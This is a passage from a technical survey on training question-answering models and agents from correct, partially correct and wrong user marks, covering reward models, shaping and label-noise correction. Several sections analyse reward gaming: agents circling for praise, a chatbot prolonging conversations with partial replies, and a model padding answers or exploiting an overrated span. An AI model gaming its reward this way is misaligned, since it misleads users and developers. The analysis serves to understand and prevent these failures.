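These results also come from single training runs. Gao and colleagues trained ten models on ten different sets of 200 first-round marks, and the models' overall F1 scores had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The gap of 7 to 8 points between one round and several is probably real, but the gap of 1.2 points between four rounds and eight could easily be chance.

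### Comparisons that are missing

The trial shows that a system trained on three-level feedback can improve. It does not show that the "partially correct" label helped, because every version used all three labels. Gao and colleagues did not test other reward values for that label with real users, and they did not try a learned reward model.

Any effect of the middle label would have been hard to detect. "Partially correct" made up 11% to 15% of the marks in the first and last rounds, or 20 to 30 marks per round. If other runs vary as much as those ten models, two reward maps would have to differ by about 9 points of F1 for the difference to show reliably with one run of each.

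Some of this work needs no new users, because the public release includes the marks, the probabilities that the model gave its answers, and the test questions. Anyone could count "partially correct" as wrong, or change its reward from 0.5 to 0.2, then retrain the starting model many times on the first round of marks and compare the averages. The later rounds are less suitable because users were marking answers from models that had already learned from the original reward map.

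The trial also lacks a comparison with ordinary annotation. Gao and colleagues paid $0.40 for each additional annotated answer, so correct answers to all 1,831 questions would have cost about $730. Training a model on them would have shown how much less a model learns from a mark than from an answer. Campos and colleagues made that comparison in simulation, using questions in conversations about Wikipedia articles. Yes-or-no marks raised F1 from 49.03 to 53.07, while annotated answers to the same questions raised it to 55.10. The marks therefore gave about two-thirds of the benefit, but the simulation used 50 marks per question on every pass.

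### Later work with generative models

No one appears to have repeated the trial with three buttons and a model that writes its own answers. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), from the same Cornell laboratory, is the closest follow-up. It used Idefics2-8B, a model that takes images and text and generates text, in a game with crowdworkers. The crowdworker sees ten abstract shapes and describes three to five of them over several turns, and the model has to select exactly those.

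After each round, an untrained copy of the same model classifies what the player wrote after each move as positive or negative feedback, so no feedback buttons are needed. "Correct. Now select the rabbit" is positive, and "no, that is a bird" is negative. Over six rounds, the best version went from completing 31% of games to 82%. Chen and colleagues brought back the original model in the last round, and it completed 33%, which suggests that the improvement was not simply due to players getting better at the game.

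They also compared two labels with three, so this trial is the closest to the missing experiment. In the three-label versions, the model could also label a reaction neutral. The table shows the share of games completed, and each figure is based on about 330 games.

| Training method | Labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating positively marked moves only | Two | 55.1% | 66.9% | 78.7% |
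| | Three | 55.8% | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| Policy gradient | Two | 50.0% | 64.4% | 70.7% |
| | Three | 56.8% | 62.4% | 70.3% |
| KTO, a method for learning from good and bad examples | Two | 45.1% | 52.0% | 46.9% |
| | Three | 50.0% | 61.7% | 66.1% |

Neither version is consistently better with the first two methods, and the 4.7-point difference in round 3 could be due to chance. The differences with KTO are large because the two-label version broke down and began producing invalid commands.

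The result is weak evidence about "partially correct", because "neutral" here means that the player gave no clear verdict. None of the three methods learns from neutral reactions. The policy-gradient version, for example, used rewards of 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative. In practice, adding the neutral label mostly moved some positive reactions into the discarded group, and Chen and colleagues found that having more data was worth slightly more noise. They also tried having the model choose among four numerical rewards, from 0 to 0.9, but it didn't use them reliably.

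Chen and colleagues' findings on negative rewards are more useful for choosing a reward map. Training only on positively marked moves did better than the policy gradient, which also used negatively marked moves with a reward of −0.1. Their explanation is that a rejection doesn't show which move would have been better. The same applies to a text span marked wrong, so a developer should at least test r_W = 0 before using a penalty. They also had several times as many interactions as the nine-round trial, but judged that this was too little data to train a reward model.

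Other researchers rely less on explicit marks. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes training directly on users' follow-up messages, without any labels. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), however, describes the feedback in such conversations as a noisy learning signal.

Nine rounds may also be too few to reveal a slow decline. Kongsilp simulated models that retrained every night on users' reactions. With the most careful method of interpreting those reactions, the models mostly maintained their performance for two weeks, but by day 60 they had lost their advantage over models that judged their own work.

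## Learning a reward function from weak ratings

Marking answers correct, partially correct or wrong puts them in order but doesn't show how far apart they are. The reward maps in earlier sections set these distances by hand. The alternative is to train a reward model that estimates them from the marks. Several methods do this, but the distances depend heavily on each method's assumptions.

### A hidden score and two cut-points

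The ordered logit model, a standard statistical tool for ranked categories, assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score, q. When a user judges the answer, random noise shifts this score up or down. The user marks the answer wrong if the shifted score is below a lower cut-point c₁, correct if it is above an upper cut-point c₂, and partially correct if it is in between. With noise from the logistic distribution, the probabilities are

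P(wrong) = σ(c₁ − q)

P(partially correct) = σ(c₂ − q) − σ(c₁ − q)

P(correct) = 1 − σ(c₂ − q)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

In a reward model, a neural network computes q from the question and the answer. Training adjusts the network and the two cut-points together to maximize the probability of the marks that users gave.

Suppose the cut-points are 0 and 1.5 and the network gives "Alban", the incomplete answer about St Albans, a score of 1. Since σ(−1) is 0.27 and σ(0.5) is 0.62, the predicted probabilities are 27% for wrong, 35% for partially correct and 38% for correct. Training on a "correct" rating raises the score in proportion to 1 − P(correct), or 0.62, while training on a "wrong" rating lowers it in proportion to 1 − P(wrong), or 0.73. For a "partially correct" rating, the change is proportional to P(wrong) − P(correct), so the score rises if this difference is positive and falls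 if it is negative.

| Score q | Wrong | Partially correct | Correct | Push from a "partially correct" mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 19% | 8% | +0.66 |
| 1 | 27% | 35% | 38% | −0.11 |
| 2.5 | 8% | 19% | 73% | −0.66 |

A "partially correct" rating therefore raises the score of an answer the model had scored low and lowers the score of one it had scored high. This doesn't require choosing a value for r_P.

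A large distance between two answers' scores still means only that users rarely give them the same mark, and one answer may not be much more useful than the other. If users always noticed padding and marked padded answers partially correct, the model would score those answers well below correct ones, even if the padding bothered nobody. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same number to q and to both cut-points leaves every probability unchanged. A developer who uses q as the reward without a baseline must therefore choose where to put zero.

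In the first round of the 2023 trial, about 41% of marks were "wrong", 11% "partially correct" and 48% "correct". If all the answers had been equally good, these shares would put the cut-points only 0.46 apart. "Partially correct" can be the most likely mark for an answer only if the gap is more than 1.39. The real answers varied in quality, so the true gap was probably wider than 0.46. Even so, a reward model trained on such data might seldom predict "partially correct" as the most likely mark, so its three probabilities would be more useful than its single best guess.

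### Rating-based reinforcement learning

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a different model, developed for simulated robots. A person watches a one- or two-second clip of the robot moving and rates it on a scale such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The reward model predicts a reward for each step in the clip, and the discounted sum of these rewards is the clip's return. The software then rescales the returns so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. An answer to a single question is like a clip with one step, so its return is its predicted reward.

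Boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, B₂ and B₃ = 1 divide this scale into one band for each of three labels. For an answer with return R, the predicted probability of label i is

Q(i) = exp[−k (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)] / (the sum of the same expression over all labels)

The exponent for a label is positive only when R lies inside that label's band, so the label whose band contains R is the most likely. A larger k makes the predictions sharper, which suits more consistent raters. The loss is the sum of −log Q(i) over all rated clips, where i is the label the person chose.

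The software sets the boundaries by sorting the predicted returns and matching the number in each band to the number of times people used that label. For 200 marks with the first-round shares, the lowest 82 predictions would fall in the "wrong" band, the next 23 in "partially correct" and the top 95 in "correct". If the predictions were evenly spread, the boundaries would be at about 0.41 and 0.52.

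With three labels, k = 30 and the boundaries above, training pulls the returns of correct answers towards 1, wrong ones towards 0 and partially correct ones towards about 0.47. White and colleagues state that a label's probability peaks when the return is in the middle of its band, so training should pull returns towards the middle. This is roughly true for the middle label but not for the other two. The R² terms cancel in the division, so the probability of "correct" keeps rising up to the top of the scale. It is 98.6% in the middle of the "correct" band and 99.98% at a return of 1.

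That 0.47 is in effect a learned middle value, but it comes from the label counts. In the last round of the trial, 16% of marks were "wrong" and 15% "partially correct", which would put the boundaries at 0.16 and 0.31 and the middle of the band at 0.23. The value of a partially correct answer would have halved because the system had improved, without any change in what users thought of such answers. If training instead separates the three groups cleanly and the software keeps recomputing the boundaries, each boundary ends up halfway between two groups and the middle group settles at 0.5, also regardless of how much users value a partial answer.

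The experiments compare different numbers of labels, which is rare. One of the researchers trained a simulated running robot using scales with two to eight labels, three times with each scale. Scales with three to seven labels worked better than those with two or eight. In simulations with automatic ratings, five or six labels beat pairwise comparisons on one robot, but on another only scales with two or three labels beat them. One expert and a few runs aren't enough to establish the best number, but the first result favours adding a third label to a binary scale.

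White and colleagues also recruited 20 people with no experience of the robots. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and they found rating less demanding. Robots trained on the ratings performed about as well as, or better than, those trained on the comparisons. Everyone used a two-label scale, so the study provides no evidence about the middle label.

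### R4: learning only the order

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), which treats the labels as ranks, with 0 for wrong, 1 for partially correct and 2 for correct, and uses no boundaries. At each training step, R4 draws one rated example from each class, predicts the return of each, and ranks the predictions. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted ranks and the labels.

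Suppose the reward model gives the three answers about Saladin's death the following scores.

| Answer | User's label | Predicted score | Predicted rank | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4 March 1193" | 0 (wrong) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| "a fever on 4 March 1193 at Damascus" | 1 (partially correct) | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| "a fever" | 2 (correct) | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |

The loss is 2/3, and it falls to zero if the first two scores are swapped. A tiny change in a score usually leaves its rank the same, so exact ranks would provide no gradient for training. R4 therefore uses "soft ranks", approximations that change smoothly with the scores.

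Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that give every higher-rated example a higher return than every lower-rated one. They call this set complete because it includes every reward function that fits the ratings, and minimal because it includes no others. Unlike the band method, R4 doesn't push all the answers with one label towards the same score. This suits "partially correct", which covers both nearly right and nearly wrong answers.

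The guarantee covers only the order of the rewards. A reward model has zero loss whether it scores correct, partially correct and wrong answers 1, 0.9 and 0 or 1, 0.1 and 0. But a policy trained on the first set of scores would learn to give a safe partial answer unless it was more than 90% sure of a full one, and the second set would lower that threshold to 10%. In a robot task, the same step-by-step rewards must produce the right order for many overlapping clips, which may narrow the range of gaps between scores that fit the ratings. A single rated answer has only one reward, so nothing in the loss narrows that range.

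The proof assumes that the person has a fixed reward function and sorts examples into classes without mistakes, and that the reward model can represent that function. It also requires accurate soft ranks, although a second theorem relaxes this. With three labels, the soft ranks can be off by as much as 0.449.

An appendix covers the case where ratings can contain errors. The expected loss for an example is then lowest when its predicted rank equals its average label, so R4 can still find the right order if better examples get higher labels on average. The analysis doesn't account for the software drawing examples according to their noisy labels.

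When the marks are noisy, averaging also brings back an assumed distance between the labels. It treats 0, 1 and 2 as evenly spaced, which in effect values a partially correct answer at 0.5 of a correct one. Suppose users always mark one answer partially correct, for an average of 1, while 55% of users mark another correct and 45% mark it wrong, for an average of 1.1. R4 would rank the second answer higher. But if a partially correct answer were worth 0.6 of a correct one, the first should rank higher, at 0.6 against 0.55.

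Drawing one example from each class also gives each mark with a rarer label more influence on training. With the label shares from the first round, each "partially correct" mark would have about four times as much influence as each "correct" mark. This keeps the more common labels from dominating training, but it also increases the effect of mistakes in what is probably the least reliable of the three labels.

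With automatic ratings, R4 learned faster or reached higher scores than White's method on all three simulated robots. A second experiment, on six tasks, also compared R4 with three methods that learn from pairwise comparisons. R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods in three of the tasks and had higher final scores in four.

Kharyal and colleagues then tested R4 with eight people, nearly all with a background in computing or AI. Seven rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target and stay there, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. After some practice, each person watched 159 clips of Reacher or 115 of Hopper. They chose how many rating levels to use, and could extend the scale if they saw something better or worse than before or skip a clip if they were unsure. The researchers drew 100 ratings per person at random,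 trained five reward models on them, and trained a new robot controller with each model.

| Task | Average final return, R4 | Average final return, White's method |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.65 | −44.62 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

Higher values are better in both tasks, and both differences were statistically significant. R4 did almost as well with people's ratings as with simulated ones, although people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true scores. Participants scored the workload of rating clips at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

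These raters used between 4 and 12 levels, so nobody tested R4 with three. They also followed written guidance that ranked typical behaviours, such as falling over at once, hopping once and hopping several times in a row. Product users would have no such guidance, and each would usually supply far fewer than 100 ratings.

### Ratings given while the task is under way

A person can rate a robot or software agent as it works through a task of many steps. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, call this shaping, a term from animal training for rewarding behaviour that gets closer and closer to the goal. In their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the trainer watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad.

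TAMER trains a model to predict the trainer's rating of each action in each situation. After each rating, the software adjusts the model to reduce the error in its prediction. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assume that a trainer who calls an action good has already considered its consequences. This makes learning much easier, since the agent doesn't have to work out which earlier action caused a later success. If the trainer gives no rating, the software doesn't update the model, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

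People need time to react, so it isn't always clear which action a rating refers to. In a fast game, the software spreads the credit over several recent actions, such as those taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the rating.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris by rating their play. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while the best earlier learner that also updated continuously took 120 games to reach about 50. Programs that searched for a good strategy over thousands of games eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, so the advantage of human ratings was speed. The model learned from these ratings also applied them to board positions the trainer had never seen, much as a reward model for answers would score unrated answers.

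### When a rating depends on recent performance

TAMER assumes that the rating a person gives an action doesn't change over time. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested that assumption by asking crowdworkers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path.

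Each worker first saw the dog complete two walks in one of these ways. On the third walk, every dog took the same detour, and workers rated its first step on a slider from −50 to 50.

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Average rating of the same first step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Workers rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise, so MacGlashan and colleagues interpret a rating as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than what the agent usually does. Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), replaces the advantage in the policy gradient with the rating. The agent needs neither a reward model nor a baseline, because the person has already made the comparison. If ratings are advantages, the method converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

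Advantages also shrink as the agent improves. Once a dog always takes the best path, that path is no better than its usual behaviour, so its advantage is zero. If feedback measures advantage, a trainer who stops praising a familiar success is still giving accurate feedback, but a model that predicts ratings could assign that success a lower value.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed how this can go wrong on a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, the trainer taught it to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer gave it one reward, but it then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still until that estimate fell below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any positive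 reward makes the action more likely. One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but could teach only the three simpler ones with TAMER.

Marks for factual answers seem to depend less on recent performance. Users in the nine-round trial judged the original model about as strictly at the end as at the start, although they had become used to a better system. The written definitions probably helped, since a paragraph either supports an answer or doesn't. Standards for "partially correct" can shift more easily, so developers who pool marks from different months could check by having users mark some old answers again.

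### How positive ratings can reward going in circles

Adding up ratings over a long task creates a different problem, because people tend to praise more than they criticize. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that 45 of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the trainers of eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than criticism.

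Giving a small positive rating to most moves is harmless if the agent considers only the next rating. But an agent that maximises the sum of all future ratings can then earn more by going round in a circle than by reaching the goal, because reaching the goal ends the task and the rewards. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit.

With a discount factor of γ, a reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as one now. (This γ is unrelated to the one that sets the entropy weight in the 2023 trial.) With γ = 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50 in total, so a single reward at the goal would have to be very large to outweigh the loop.

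Knox and Stone took 19 reward models learned from people who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley, and trained new agents to maximise each model's predicted ratings with different discount factors. Without discounting (γ = 1), all 19 agents got the worst possible score, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. These agents earned more predicted reward than the ones that reached the top. The people had originally trained an agent that considered only the next rating, so Knox and Stone also had 42 people train agents with various discount factors from the start. The success rate again fell as γ rose.

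One solution is to use a low γ. Another is to send the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal, instead of ending the task, so that it can keep earning rewards. With this change, agents with γ = 0.99 learned successfully in a small maze. The problem partly returned when the agent updated its estimates mainly for places near its current position, as many practical learning methods do.

A conversation can contain the same kind of loop. Suppose a system gets 1 for each correct reply, 0.5 for each partially correct one and −0.1 for each wrong one, and learns to maximise the total. It earns 1 if it answers a question correctly at once and the user leaves, but 3 if it gives four partially correct replies first. Subtracting 1 from every reward would remove the incentive to prolong the conversation, but could encourage the system to end a difficult one early. Adding a constant to the rewards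 can therefore change the best policy in tasks of variable length, even when the developer knows the reward of every action.

### Shaping without changing the goal

The loop problem also affects rewards that programmers write themselves. As Klassen (2016) recounts in lecture slides, researchers in 1998 rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

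Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a rule that prevents this. The developer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s of the task, usually an estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Progress earns a bonus, and going backwards costs the same amount, apart from the discount. To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra rewards along a path that starts in s₀, with the usual discounting:

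[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀) and a term for the final state. If the final state has a potential of zero, or the task goes on forever with γ below 1, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from multiplying the rewards by a positive number, no other kind of change is safe for every task.

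In the conversation example, the developer could use the user's latest mark as the potential: 1 for correct, 0.5 for partially correct and 0 for wrong, with 0 before the first reply and after the conversation ends. Only a conversation that ends with a correct answer earns a real reward of 1. With γ = 1, the first of the four partially correct replies earns +0.5 and the other three earn nothing. The correct reply earns another +0.5, and the system loses 1 when the conversation ends. Adding the real reward brings the total to 1, the same as for answering correctly at once. With γ slightly below 1, the quick answer earns more.

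The extra rewards can still speed up learning, because the agent finds out early which steps bring it closer to the goal. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, since the agent would then need to look only one step ahead. A learned model of users' ratings could supply an approximate potential. Errors in the model might slow learning, but they wouldn't change which policy is best.

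Shaping does not help with a single rated answer, because there are no later steps. The question is the only state, so every possible answer gets the same extra reward, −Φ(question), which works like a baseline. Shaping becomes useful in long conversations or tasks with many steps, where users react along the way.

### A learned reward or a fixed map

The main advantage of a reward model is that it can score answers no user has marked. In the Saladin example, a system with a fixed map would show "a fever" instead of "4 March 1193" only after nine "wrong" marks in a row. A reward model that had learned from other questions that a date is a wrong answer to "What did he die from?" could prefer "a fever" straight away. Because the model learns an absolute score, it can also rate all the answers in a group as bad. This meets Garg and colleagues' objection to rewarding the least bad answer, but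 only if the training software doesn't then subtract the group average.

A fixed map from ratings to rewards adds no errors of its own. Users make mistakes, but the random ones tend to average out over many marks. A reward model's mistake affects every similar answer, and training favours the answers that the model overrates. Suppose a paragraph contains 200 plausible wrong spans and the reward model badly overrates each with an independent probability of 1%. The chance that it overrates at least one is then 87%, and the policy will learn to select that span. The risk is greatest for spans unlike any that users have marked, and a system that always shows its top answer collects no marks on most of them. If users approve of wrong answers, a reward model trained on their live reactions will also extend that error to similar answers.

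The first round of the 2023 trial had only about 23 "partially correct" marks, too few to show what such answers have in common. Chen and colleagues thought even their larger dataset was too small for a reward model.

With enough marks, a developer can combine the two approaches. An ordered logit model predicts the probability of each label, and the developer's own reward map turns those probabilities into a reward:

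r_C × P(correct) + r_P × P(partially correct) + r_W × P(wrong)

For "Alban", with probabilities of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27 and rewards of 1, 0.5 and −0.1, this gives an expected reward of 0.53. The reward model estimates only how likely users are to give each label, because that is all it can learn from their marks. The developer chooses how much each label is worth and can change those values without retraining the model.

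The predictions are also easy to check against marks kept out of training. Of the answers to which the model gives a 35% chance of "partially correct", about 35% should have that mark. The developer should repeat this check after training the policy, using fresh marks on the answers that the reward model scores highest, because its errors on those answers do the most damage.

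## Errors in the labels and how to correct for them

Gao and colleagues examined 100 exchanges from the first round of their 2023 trial and judged the user's mark to be faulty in 18 of them. Given the sample size, the true error rate is likely between about 12% and 27%. They didn't report which labels users had confused. They trained on all the marks, including the faulty ones, except those from people who abused the task, for example by asking the same question every time. Their users had passed a test on the guidelines, so ordinary users probably make more errors.

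The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but if users consistently mark partially correct answers "correct", the system learns to prefer different answers than it would with accurate labels.

### When false approvals outnumber true ones

In the 2022 simulations, Gao and colleagues tested random errors by flipping 8% or 20% of the rewards, so that a wrong answer could earn 1 and an exact match −0.1. Flipping 8% hardly lowered final scores on any dataset where learning had worked without errors. With 20% flipped, learning could fail if the starting model was weak, as it did on SQuAD when the model had begun with only 64 annotated answers.

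This may be because more than four in five of the answers that earned a reward of 1 were wrong. That starting model got about 5% of its answers exactly right, so 1,000 answers would include roughly 50 right ones and 950 wrong ones. After flipping 20% of the rewards, 40 right answers and 190 wrong answers would earn a reward of 1. With a model that starts out 70% right, 560 right answers and only 60 wrong ones would earn it.

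The small penalty makes this worse. If a share p of the rewards is flipped, a wrong answer earns an average of

−0.1 × (1 − p) + 1 × p

This is −0.012 when p is 8% and +0.12 when p is 20%. Gao and colleagues use no baseline, so once p exceeds about 9%, training makes wrong answers more likely on average.

The three-label map for text spans (1, 0.5 and −0.1) has the same weakness. Suppose users mislabel 18% of answers and split the errors evenly between the two other labels. A wrong span receives an average reward of 0.82 × (−0.1) + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 1, or +0.053. A correct span receives 0.856, about 16 times as much, which may be why training still worked. A developer would need to set r_W below about −0.16 to make wrong spans less likely under these errors.

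### Coarse, variable and skewed ratings

People's error rates vary. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) modelled three ways human ratings differ from an exact score. They distorted BLEU scores, which measure the overlap between a translation and a reference, before giving them to the learner.

The first distortion rounds a score between 0 and 1 to the nearest multiple of 1/g. Setting g to 2 would produce three levels: scores below 0.25 become 0, scores above 0.75 become 1, and those in between become 0.5.

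The second makes the ratings vary from one rater to the next. To set a realistic amount of variation, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 translations that several crowdworkers had each rated on a 100-point scale. Raters mostly agreed about very good and very bad translations but not about middling ones. In the fitted model, ratings have a standard deviation of about 7 points when the average is 90 and about 33 points when it is 50. This is more evidence that "partially correct" is probably the least reliable of the three labels.

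The third distortion skews the ratings, because non-experts may be consistently harsher or more lenient than experts.

With realistic amounts of distortion, the system earned about as much reward during training as with exact scores and translated new sentences about as well. But it learned from more than 160,000 simulated ratings per language pair, while the nine-round trial had fewer than 2,000 marks. The simulated variation also depended only on a translation's score, whereas real raters may make more errors on some kinds of translation than on others of the same quality.

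### Errors that move the middle value

Suppose that for a share ε of answers, the user ignores the answer and picks one of the three labels at random. An answer that deserves a reward of r then earns an average of

(1 − ε) × r + ε × (r_C + r_P + r_W) / 3

The second term is the same for every answer, and the first term multiplies every difference between rewards by 1 − ε. The middle value, m, is a ratio of two such differences, so it does not change.

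Lopsided errors do change it. The table below, called a confusion matrix, shows an invented example in which users are lenient and mark half of all partially correct answers "correct".

| True quality | Marked "correct" | Marked "partially correct" | Marked "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Partially correct | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Wrong | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, a partially correct answer earns 0.50 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.70 on average. The next table compares these errors with random ones.

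| | No errors | 30% of labels picked at random | Lenient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, correct answer | 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Average reward, partially correct answer | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average reward, wrong answer | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Middle value, m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of error shrink the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers to 0.7, but only the lenient users' errors raise the reward for a partially correct answer relative to the other two. The developer intended the model to commit to a specific answer when it is more than 50% sure, but the model now learns a threshold of 71%. If it is 60% sure that Saladin died of "a fever", that answer earns an average of 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.62, while the partially correct "a fever on 4 March 1193 at Damascus" earns 0.70. The model therefore learns to pad its answer, although the developer's reward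 map favours the short one.

Collecting more marks doesn't help, because the averages converge on the distorted values. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. It also notes that errors in the rewards can change which policy is best.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

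If the developer knows the confusion matrix, there is a way to undo the distortion. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace the reward for each label with a corrected one, chosen so that the average over users' errors equals the intended reward. In the example, the corrected rewards r̂_C, r̂_P and r̂_W have to satisfy three equations, one for each true quality:

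0.85 × r̂_C + 0.10 × r̂_P + 0.05 × r̂_W = 1

0.50 × r̂_C + 0.40 × r̂_P + 0.10 × r̂_W = 0.5

0.15 × r̂_C + 0.10 × r̂_P + 0.75 × r̂_W = 0

The corrected rewards are C⁻¹R, where C is the confusion matrix and R lists the intended rewards. This gives about 1.214 for "correct" and −0.214 for both "partially correct" and "wrong".

A "partially correct" mark must therefore earn the same reward as a "wrong" one. This is because users mark correct answers "correct" 85% of the time, partially correct ones 50% and wrong ones 15%, so the three rates are already evenly spaced. A map of 1, 0 and 0 would also give m = 0.5. Lenient users give partially correct answers enough credit by marking half of them "correct", so any extra reward for the middle label would be too much.

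The corrected reward has to be right on average, because the policy gradient averages over many marks. The reward for an individual mark may look strange, and it differs from the best guess of that answer's true value. Suppose that 48% of answers are truly correct, 11% partially correct and 41% wrong. About a third of the answers marked "partially correct" would then belong to each group, and their average true value would be 0.53. Using these best guesses as rewards (0.83, 0.53 and 0.09 for the three labels) would raise m to 0.75, further from the intended 0.5 than with no correction.

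Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks and video games. At error rates of 10% and 30%, it raised a standard learning method's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% and 80.8%, respectively. A game-playing program can try similar actions many thousands of times, so errors can average out. A question-answering system with a few hundred marks has much less data.

### What the correction costs

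Corrected rewards are more spread out, so individual updates are noisier. In the example, a partially correct answer earns either 1.214 or −0.214, with equal probability. Estimating its true reward with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 51 marks. With the original rewards, 11 marks would give the same precision, but the estimate would center on the wrong value, 0.70.

Wang and colleagues prove that one learning method needs at most on the order of 1/det(C)² times as many samples as it would with error-free rewards. The determinant, det(C), is 1 when users make no errors and 0 when the labels can't separate the three levels of answer quality, such as when users label partially correct answers exactly as they label correct ones. No correction is possible if the determinant is 0. In the example the determinant is 0.21, so the factor is about 23.

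The developer also has to estimate the matrix. Wang and colleagues do this by collecting several rewards for the same action in the same situation and treating the most common one as the truth. This requires a fixed true reward for each action and repeated observations, which a system with one mark per question doesn't have. Even with repeated marks, the method would fail if most users made the same error.

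Experts can instead check a sample of marked answers. If they check 200 answers and 11% are truly partially correct, the middle row of the matrix is estimated from only 22 answers. The estimate of 0.50 for "marked correct" then has a standard error of about 0.11. The table shows how much the corrected rewards change if this estimate is off by 0.10, the share marked "partially correct" has an offsetting error, and the other entries are correct.

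| Share of partially correct answers marked "correct" | r̂_C | r̂_P | r̂_W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.18 | 0.11 | −0.25 |
| 0.50 | 1.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| 0.60 | 1.29 | −0.86 | −0.14 |

Within this ordinary margin of error, the right value for a "partially correct" mark could be anywhere from a small reward to a penalty six times as large as the one for "wrong". Halving the standard error to 0.05 would take about 100 partially correct answers, and finding them would mean checking roughly 900 answers in total. The nine-round trial collected only 1,831 marks, so an operation of that size would do better to spend the money on expert answers and train on those directly. The full correction makes more sense for a product with a large stream of marks.

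Wang and colleagues also suggest mixing the original and corrected rewards. In the example, an equal mixture gives rewards of 1.11, 0.14 and −0.11, which lowers m from 0.71 to 0.59. For partially correct answers, the mixture has about half the variance of the full correction. It is safer than the full correction when the expert sample is small. Clearer instructions for the middle button might help more than either correction.

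### Noisy rewards in group-relative training

Recent work on noisy rewards mostly concerns binary rewards from automatic checkers and reward models. Two error rates describe such a checker: ρ⁺, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and ρ⁻, the share of correct answers it rejects. If the true reward is r* (1 or 0), the average observed reward is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × r*

As long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, correct answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, and the errors only shrink the difference. Inverting the formula gives the corrected reward, (r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), where r is the observed reward.

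El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that this correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so it has no effect in group-relative training that divides by the standard deviation. But the three-label correction can change m, which the division can't reverse. In the example, the correction moves the assigned m from 0.5 to 0.

Without the division, the correction only scales every advantage up by a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻). This restores the weight of the rewards relative to the KL penalty. A developer could get much the same effect without estimating error rates, by weakening the penalty and adjusting the step size.

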